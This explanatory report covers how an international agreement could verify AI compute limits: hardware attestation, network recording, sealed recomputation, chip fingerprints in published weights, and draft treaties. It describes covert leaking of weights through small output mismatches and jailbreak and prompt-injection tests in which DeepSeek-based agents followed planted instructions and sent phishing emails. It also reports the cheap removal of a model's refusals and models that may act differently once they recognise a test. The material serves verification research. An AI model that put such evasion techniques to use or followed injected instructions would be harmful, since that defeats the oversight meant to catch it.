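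Inspectors have to trust the chip's designer and its factory, and trust that the key is still secret. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements, just as a smuggler could in a location check. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the technology already works on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive, but extremely sensitive ones will require serious investment in data centre security. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-funded government. An attestation covers only work done inside the secure area, so inspectors need another way to account for the rest of the chip's time.

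### Recording what enters and leaves

A cluster that trained a model in secret would normally have to send out the weights, or at least the model's answers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting recording devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, and the developer has to show which declared work produced that data.

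Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics, because optical splitters, which are passive glass parts with no chips, give each side a copy of the light in the fibre. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the developer has not altered them. The device also evens out the timing of messages and overwrites unused fields, since either could carry a hidden signal. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers it needs, so that neither controls the result.

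The worst remaining gap is in the model's answers. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches when they recompute an answer, a developer can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the developer controls every answer. Exact recomputation would close most of the gap, so Cankaya's results on inference matter for network recording too.

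Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would check data leaving the cluster, so it wouldn't directly detect secret work whose results stayed inside. The design also depends on data having no way out except the recorded cables, which guards and inspections would have to ensure.

Recorders inside the cluster would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap a chip's links to its memory or to neighbouring chips, which carry terabytes a second. The links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and would be easier to tap, but tapping them would reveal less about what each chip is doing.

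### Limits on connections between chips

Inspectors could rule out some kinds of work without recording anything. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Slow connections can carry text to customers, but not the adjustments to a model's weights that chips exchange during a large training run.

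Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token. The group then needs to send about 1 megabyte a second. At that speed, a single 2-terabyte exchange for a trillion-weight model would take about 23 days. But chat services usually wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and a connection fast enough for that would cut the exchange to 11 hours. Negotiators would therefore have to specify the data format as well as the number of chips.

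This method needs physical inspection but no access to anyone's code, which should make it easier to accept. Its weakness is that 128 H100s could still perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in six months. That is less than a hundredth of a 10^26 cap, but plenty to train an existing model further. Training methods that exchange data less often would also gradually weaken the limit. Chips that can only do inference would be a more permanent version of the same idea.

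### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious plan would put a small second processor, called a guarantee processor, beside every AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the chip may connect to. A sealed case would disable the device if somebody tampered with it. Governments could agree on new rules and update the software without replacing the chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

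Rival governments would both have to believe that the processor had no hidden flaws. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the governments review an existing design, create one together, or pair two processors, one from each bloc, which must agree before the device does anything. They also suggest putting inspectors in the factories and examining perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

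Even then, the examiners would have to recognise the alteration. Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026) cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore advises researchers to give low priority to developing chips that both sides trust, and to combine simple parts that both can inspect with computers that each side trusts for itself.

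### How to get an answer without seeing the model

Developers won't hand their weights, training data and customers' messages to a rival government, so in Cankaya's draft the recomputation happens in a sealed room inside the developer's data centre. The verifier sends in the hash of the record it wants to check, and the developer brings in the data, which must match the hash. Each side recomputes the work on its own equipment. Only a short message in an agreed format, such as "this record is genuine and within the rules", leaves the room, and both sides can see it.

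The machine that repeats the calculation doesn't receive the developer's claimed answer. A much simpler computer compares the two results afterwards. Even a sabotaged machine would therefore have to do the calculation to produce a matching result, because it couldn't copy the developer's answer.

Each side has to trust its own simple computer, the glass parts that carry the messages, and the guards and cameras around the room. A dishonest verifier could still leak a single bit by pretending a check had failed, so the agreement would need a limit on unexplained failures. The room contains the full weights, so it needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. This should be practical, since the room might hold as few as three racks of equipment.

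Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for such a room, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The verifier usually still learns the model's basic structure, such as its number of layers.

The proofs take far longer to produce than the answers. *Seal, Then Sample*, which covers models with up to 70 billion weights, reports about 13.9 hours per inference for a large model. Running the model in whole-number arithmetic took most of that time, and preparing the proof took only 21 minutes. The verifier could then check the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. To save time, the developer proves only 5 of the 163 parts of the calculation. If one part were false and the 5 were chosen at random, a single proof would have about a 3% chance of catching it.

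Random sampling makes even slow proofs useful. Cankaya's draft uses an earlier result in which a proof for a 13-billion-weight model took about 803 seconds on one chip. A developer with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's answers broke the rule. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, but this covers only inference.

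### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

A developer can show that a declared site stayed under a compute cap by accounting for its chips' time. The 16,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in six months. If inspectors confirmed what the chips were doing for 90% of that time, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the remaining 10%, too little for the site to have carried out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP on its own.

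The site could still have contributed to a divided run. Twenty sites with 10,400 chips each and 10% of their time unexplained would together have the equivalent of 20,800 chips, enough for the divided run. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across all sites, including those owned by different companies. They could also require developers to explain more of this time, but small experiments, broken chips and ordinary scientific computing will always leave some doubt. Shavit found no straightforward way of using the chip itself to distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, and expected some chips to need an exemption.

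### Proving that a test took place

A developer can use the same tools to prove that it ran a named test on a particular model. It puts the weights and the test into the sealed room or a secure area on a chip, and an agreed program runs the test. The program then signs a statement giving the model's fingerprint, its score and the date of the test. Later checks of the answers sent to customers can show whether the model in service has the same fingerprint.

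Outside testers could compare fingerprints to check whether the released model was the one they had tested. Apollo Research, for example, saw only a near-final version of Astra. The fingerprint would also have to cover any filters and standing instructions that affect the model's behaviour, because the same weights can be much more dangerous without them. If the developer changed anything, it would have to repeat the test or show that the rules allowed the change.

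But even a perfect proof cannot show whether the test was adequate. Astra's results in AISI's cyber exercise depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, and a developer could choose the more flattering result and prove it beyond doubt. The proof also would not show whether the model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour in response. Scher and Thiergart also warn that inspectors may be unable to verify important properties of AI systems even if they solve the problems of security and authenticity.

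### False alarms and missing evidence

Checking a model's arithmetic is easier than checking, for example, whether customers used it to design weapons or whether its training data included certain material. Under Cankaya's draft, AI software would read the sampled records inside the sealed room. If it read 10,000 records a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise ten false alarms daily. One critic of the draft argues that inspectors could learn to ignore the warnings and miss a real violation.

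Cankaya accepts that the two sides would need to measure typical error rates before the agreement began and decide in advance how to investigate a mismatch. An investigation might start with another recomputation and end with people examining the equipment. The draft does not specify the details, which would be hard to settle during a dispute because one government would blame the mismatch on a broken chip and the other would call it a violation.

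All these methods depend on somebody declaring the site and keeping records. Inspectors who found a powerful model running in a monitored data centre could establish exactly which weights it used. But if the developer had trained it at an undeclared site, the inspectors would have no training transcript to recompute and would have to look for evidence in the model itself.

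## What published models reveal about how they were made

Inspectors who can't find a training site may still be able to examine the model trained there if the developer publishes its weights. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported traces of restricted Nvidia chips in six open-weight models released between April and November 2026. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, the report from his research group, Unemployment Labs, covers two models each from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. The weights contain patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. Older models from the same companies match the previous generation, Hopper.

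American officials and newspapers had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence. DePue didn't need an informant or satellite images, because anyone can download the model files.

### How a chip arranges the starting values

A model's weights start out as random-looking numbers that the computer calculates from a number called the seed. In PyTorch, a common program for building models, the same seed and settings give the same numbers every time, so engineers can repeat an experiment.

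A chip has billions of weights to fill, so it divides the work among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers and places them at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 threads share the job, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 threads share it.

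| Position | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The numbers are the same, but after position 40 they are all in different positions. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, reports that 6% of the values overlap in DePue's example.

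On a real chip, the number of threads depends on how many processing units it has:

**threads = processing units × 2,048**

An H100 has 132 units, so it uses 270,336 threads for a large job. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips have 148 units and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152 and use 311,296. An analyst who works out the number of threads therefore knows the family of chip, but not the exact model. For example, the H100, the H200 and the H800 (a version made for China) all have 132 units.

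Training changes most of a model's weights from their starting values, but it adjusts a weight only if that weight affects the model's predictions. A model's vocabulary usually includes some tokens that never appear in the training text, and the weights for those tokens can stay almost exactly as they were. Other weights keep a faint resemblance to their starting values, which an analyst can detect only by comparing a great many weights.

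### Six trillion combinations

DePue knew neither the seeds nor the thread counts, so he searched about six trillion combinations for the ones that best reproduced the surviving values. With that many attempts, some wrong combinations will fit fairly well by luck. By DePue's calculation, the best-fitting wrong combination should score about 8 sigma, or 8 times the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The best combinations for the six models scored between 49 and 1,385 sigma. He also tested these combinations on weights he had left out of the search, because a combination that fitted only by luck would fail to reproduce them.

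He then ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips. DeepSeek had used the same seed for its older V3 model and for V4-Flash, which made the two easy to compare. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in V3, and a B300 did not. For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit, and the H100 reproduced none. Of the remaining rows, 16 were very similar and training had partly changed 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). Changing the seed by one eliminated the match.

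DePue tested 13 surviving rows for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a rented GB200, which reproduced all of them. He has not reported a physical test for the other four models, so the evidence for them is statistical.

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, but a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. None of these developers had tried to hide their chips.

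DePue found one other chip that could produce the same patterns, AMD's MI300X. It has 304 processing units, but its owner can switch some off, and with 148 or 152 running it arranges the numbers as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do. However, AMD and Nvidia chips round one calculation slightly differently. Of the 377 surviving values in V4-Flash where the difference should show, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue still thinks AMD very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way. The MI300X also needs a licence for export to China, so a developer that used it would still have had access to restricted chips.

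### Where the chips were, and what else they did

The pattern shows which chip created the starting values, a step that takes a tiny fraction of the time needed for training. A developer could do this step on one machine and train the model on another. This is a realistic possibility for DeepSeek, since press reports suggest it trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz describes the patterns as fingerprints from training. This goes further than DePue, who considers training on Blackwell a reasonable inference but not one the evidence proves.

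A later model can also inherit the pattern. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models probably represent five large training runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches a B200 or B300. If a developer claimed to have trained a model from scratch, an inspectorate could use matching starting values to show that the developer had built on an existing one.

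The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. DePue estimates that the five runs together needed between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwell chips, assuming the models were trained on that kind of chip. The Wall Street Journal has reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips are going into data centres in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. About a quarter of those would have been enough for all five runs. A Chinese developer could have rented the chips abroad, and the American rule restricting such rentals took effect only on 19 November, after all six models had been released. The study therefore cannot establish that anyone broke export law.

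The fingerprint is more useful when combined with other evidence. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. DePue's result for Kimi K3 fits a GB200 or GB300. The two sources are largely independent, although DePue knew about the allegations when he chose which models to examine.

### From the fingerprint to the size of the run

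DePue estimated each run's compute from the number of weights and training tokens, counting only the weights that the model uses for each token. He then calculated how many chips the run would need to finish in the assumed time. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

The estimates for the newer models are much less certain:

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
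|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives the study's total as around 12,000 chips, well above the sum of the best estimates in the table. DePue says he is not confident in the figures, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

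If 2,500 GB200 chips trained Kimi K3 for two and a half months at 35% utilisation, they performed about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format, or twice that in 8-bit. Either figure would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below a cap of 10^26. An inspector could count the weights in the published file but would have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. A developer could understate that number to appear below a threshold, and the inspector could not detect this from the file alone.

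### Who has checked the result

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but has not named them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites an analysis of 14 November that found the public repository had data for five sets of weights, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. At that point, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The four Chinese companies had not commented in the sources that The Vanguard reviewed in mid-November.

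Other researchers could settle much of this fairly cheaply, because the weights are public and they can rent a B300 by the hour. Such evidence would help an inspectorate, because a government that distrusted the result could repeat the test on its own chips without asking anybody for access, which few other verification methods allow.

The method may stop working now that developers know about it. They could generate the starting values on an ordinary processor, delete the rows for unused tokens before publication, or copy the arrangement of an older chip. Each would cost almost nothing compared with the training run. DePue's test with the MI300X shows that one chip can already reproduce another's arrangement. He found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek removed one. An agreement could require developers to keep the original starting values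 and give inspectors the seed, but a developer hiding a run could falsify them.

The study found that the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper and showed no sign of Blackwell. The absence of Blackwell is weaker evidence than a match to it would be, since these companies could have created the starting values on old chips and trained on new ones.

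### What developers disclose about their chips

DePue had to reconstruct information that a developer could have given in one line. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, along with any linked papers and code. For more than 40% of the models, it found no public sign of which chips the developer had used for training.

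The count by Ríos and colleagues may overstate how often developers disclose their hardware. They treat the use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, but a developer that trained on other chips might still publish code for Nvidia chips because its users own them. Of the notable developers, only Zhipu had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips in the documents the researchers searched.

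Secrecy about hardware is also common outside China. Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of notable models whose weights are not public, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used several makes of chip, and neither says which chips trained which model. An inspectorate that treated silence about hardware as suspicious would suspect most of the industry.

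### Safety tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

Published weights also let outsiders test how a model behaves without the developer's permission. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco, a networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania tried to make DeepSeek's R1 model answer 50 harmful requests. They used an automated method of finding jailbreaks, and R1 answered all 50. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* gives these results for R1 and five American models:

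| Model | Developer | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later version of R1 in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI chose. CAISI also had the models work as agents and planted hostile instructions in the material they read. Agents based on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models, and in simulations some of them sent phishing emails or ran malware. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so it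 would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat its tests, and they can because the DeepSeek model's weights are public.

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong and colleagues, 2026) found that Moonshot's model was about as capable as leading American models in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. As part of the evaluation, an expert used about ten hours' work and less than $500 of computing to train the model to refuse only 5% of a standard set of harmful requests, down from 100%.

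Both companies have published some safety testing of their own. In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of an early version of GPT-4o, and as better when combined with the company's filters. Moonshot included the results of simulated attacks in its technical report on Kimi K2, but released K2.5 without publishing a safety evaluation. A missing evaluation doesn't show that a model went untested, since the company may have tested it privately.

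### Why a poor result does not prove neglect

Cisco's table gives good reason not to infer carelessness from a bad score. GPT-4o answered 86% of the harmful requests, although OpenAI had tested it extensively and published an account of the testing. Llama 3.1 did nearly as badly as R1, and Meta had published safety tests of it too. An inspector who assumed that any model scoring above 80% came from a developer that had skipped its tests would have been wrong about two of the three models above that level.

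A developer may also rely on safeguards outside the model. DeepSeek's filters protect people who use its own service, but the downloaded weights come without them. Poor test results from the weights alone are fair grounds for criticizing the decision to publish them, but weaker evidence of how carefully the developer runs its service. An agreement would have to specify whether it covers publishing weights or running a service.

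Outsiders may even be testing a version of the model that the developer didn't make. After the $500 of extra training, Kimi K2.5 would fail almost any safety test, and the failures would reveal nothing about Moonshot's work. An inspector could check the file's cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the weights, but hosts could still run the same weights differently. Ríos and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scored from roughly 0% to 85% on the same science test, depending on which company hosted it. Safety results could vary for the same reason.

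Developers may also be following different rules. China's binding rules apply to services for the public, and a company could work hard to satisfy Chinese regulators yet do badly in an American test of hostile instructions. A model with a 100% failure rate could still comply with an international rule that required only testing. If the rule set a maximum failure rate, CAISI's 94% would be strong evidence of a violation, though such tests can be unreliable.

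### Training on another model's answers

A developer can save a lot of computation by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. This matters for a compute cap because the computation that went into the stronger model doesn't appear in the new developer's total. The stronger model's safety training may not carry over, since the developer can collect answers about programming and leave out refusals.

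In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of those to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion, roughly a thousandth of the text in a large training run. That could still matter late in training, when developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples.

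The evidence for these accusations comes from Anthropic's account records, which outsiders can't inspect. The published models are much less informative. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, but the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, and a model can learn to say this from them. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its training data included web pages with answers by OpenAI's models, but denied copying their reasoning to train R1. Cisco compares the problem to software made from other companies' components, except that a model's weights come with no list of what went into them. Cisco also notes that even a successful analysis of which model descends from which does not show where the training data came from.

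### Models that nobody publishes

The amount of evidence depends on how much the developer releases. Teaching slides from the USC INK Lab, a university research group, distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, which outsiders can use only by sending text and receiving text. A third group consists of models that a developer uses only internally:

| Evidence | Open-weight model | Closed model on sale | Model kept in-house |
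|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values that identify a chip | Sometimes | No | No |
| Number of weights | Yes | Only estimates | No |
| Behaviour in outside tests | Yes, usually without the developer's filters | Yes, with the filters | No |
| Distillation | Weak signs in the answers, or records at the company whose model the developer copied | The same | Only that company's records |

DePue could examine Chinese developers because many of them release their weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. An inspectorate that relied on this method would find most of its violations among the developers that revealed the most, and other developers might stop publishing.

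Even for open models, this evidence comes too late for an agreement meant to stop a dangerous training run, because outsiders can look for the fingerprint only after the developer has finished training and released the model. DePue estimates that most of the runs took two to three months. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and V4 in April 2026, so the weights show only that DeepSeek switched to Blackwell at some point in those sixteen months.

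A developer that broke such an agreement would have no reason to publish the model. It could use the model for its own research, or hand it to its government, without giving outsiders a file to download or a service to query. Apart from the developer's staff, the only people with evidence that the model existed might be those who supplied the chips and electricity.

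## What the draft international agreements would monitor

If a developer never publishes its model, inspectors have nothing to examine afterwards, so an agreement would have to detect the training run while it is happening or prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs. Writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, Daley described an agreement that would let the United States and China keep training models but require them to declare their largest runs. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run them.

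No government has adopted any of these designs.

| Design | What it forbids | What inspectors would look for | Does it check safety practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and large clusters outside declared sites | Missing chips, hidden clusters and unapproved training | Only in medium-sized runs, where inspectors examine the methods and results |
| Daley's declaration agreement | Undeclared training above a threshold | Large runs that nobody declared | No |
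| Inference-only chips | Making chips that can train, and training on existing ones | Factories making the wrong chips, and old chips doing training | Only if the chips accept nothing but approved models |

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to postpone AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. Their limits are therefore far below the cap of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier examples:

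| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than 10 weeks |

The times assume 8-bit calculations at 50% utilisation. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. But as the last row of the table shows, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could exceed the limit on further training in under three months.

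Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, its connections, and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until a new technical body certified its destruction.

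Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule would give honest owners a strong reason to keep good records.

For a medium-sized run, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and training data in advance and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

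This is the closest any of the three designs comes to checking safety practice, but runs too small to need approval can still change a model significantly. Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals took $500 of computing, or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP if an H100 costs $2 an hour. That is less than a twentieth of the amount that triggers monitoring.

The low cap leaves inspectors little time. A declared site with 16,000 H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in under two days, and one with 100,000 could do so in about seven hours. Inspectors would also have to account for nearly everything the chips did, because a forbidden run could take just 0.4% of the computing that 16,000 H100s can do in six months.

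A hidden site would be harder still. About 160 H100s could reach the cap in six months while drawing only about 0.2 MW. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could finish a forbidden run in about a month, possibly before anyone found it. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of run below which governments can no longer enforce it. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, their own cap may be close to that point.

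Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms could reduce that amount. The treaty would also restrict research on such algorithms. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, informants and intelligence. An unfamiliar technique in a medium-sized training run would suggest that someone had broken the research ban. Research that never reached an inspected run would be discovered only if someone disclosed it.

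The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government accused of a breach could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose. This avoids the arguments about intent that weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. Members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. If the chips had a remote off switch, a council of member states could use it.

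That council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would need consensus for any new action, including approving challenge inspections. Taken by itself, this rule would let either government block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still use its satellites and spies, as the draft encourages, but neither could count on the treaty's inspectors in a dispute with the other.

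### Daley's declaration agreement

Under Daley's agreement, developers could train models of any size if they declared every run above a set amount of computation beforehand and let monitors follow it. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A secretariat run by both countries would compare limited reports from these records with chip inventories, and ask for access if the two didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were serious and what would follow.

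The agreement would give each side warning. If China knew that an American company was about to start a much larger training run than any before, it would have time to respond and less reason to keep its own programme on an emergency footing. Daley assumes that both governments want this warning system. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would not want it, because it could lose that lead by warning its rival.

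Even accurate monthly reports could reveal a breach too late. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 H100s could complete an undeclared run in about a month, so a secretariat might learn of it only after it had finished. Weekly reports would usually leave time to object. The reports would also have to cover every company and country involved, because a developer could split a run among them so that each part stayed below the threshold.

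A developer could declare a training run, let the monitors watch it, test the resulting model carelessly or not at all, and still comply. But other governments would learn from the declaration that the model existed, which they might not otherwise know if the developer kept it in-house. They could then ask how the developer had tested it.

### Chips that can only run models

The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, explained the third design to Nautilus. The design would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Existing models would remain available because factories would make chips for inference instead of training.

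Training involves two steps that inference does not, which are working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change and then storing the new weights. A chip that did these steps very inefficiently could still run models that answer customers' questions well. Holliday says the chips could also accept only models that had met safety standards. Someone would still have to decide whether the tests for those standards were good enough.

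Existing inference chips are not guaranteed to prevent training. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post that shows how to train on Amazon's Inferentia, a chip designed for inference. They think chips that are impractical for training are moderately feasible and would take one to four years to develop. Some chips perform operations in a fixed order, which may already make them unsuitable for training, but a government might spend a great deal to get around such limits. For example, it could make small random changes to the weights and keep those that improved the answers. This method needs only inference, though far more of it. A chip that accepted only approved weights would block this method too.

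Inspectors would have a good chance of detecting forbidden chip production early. Fithian points out that one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the mirrors for those machines. A new chip factory also takes years to build. China has come closest to making everything itself, but Fithian says it still needs foreign parts.

The weak point is the millions of chips that can already train models. Governments would have to register most of them and check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that buys $10 million of computers will normally report the purchase so that it can deduct the cost. This should work for ordinary companies, but it would not catch a government hiding its own project or smugglers with false papers like those in the Super Micro case.

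The old chips would also outlast the pause. Data centres usually replace chips after a few years because better ones are available, but during a pause they would have no better training chips to buy. If 2% broke each year, more than 80% would still work after ten years. The parties to an agreement would have to keep monitoring them throughout the pause or pay owners to destroy them.

Fithian argues that the scale of training would make cheating difficult. By his estimate, OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and he says China has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI. This argument is good for the first few years but weakens as algorithms improve. If they improved by a factor of 1.8 a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, the same run would need about 280 chips after ten years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers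 would have fewer chips for experiments, but the agreement would still be most vulnerable near its end.

Stopping training also does not stop existing models from becoming more useful or more dangerous. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times, sometimes costing as much as a small training run. The 64 copies of Astra that broke into a hardened browser were doing inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart by monitoring chips, which would make the old chips harder to police.

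### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access a country needs to detect cheating can also reveal the other side's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two countries can agree only if the side being inspected will allow enough access to satisfy the inspector.

Daley uses the 1963 nuclear test ban talks to illustrate the problem. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which saw inspections as an opportunity for espionage, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

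For AI, there may be very little overlap between what inspectors need to know and what a country can safely reveal. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival government could use this information to work out how quickly the country could prepare for a larger run, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. It might also learn trade secrets about how a leading laboratory organises its training.

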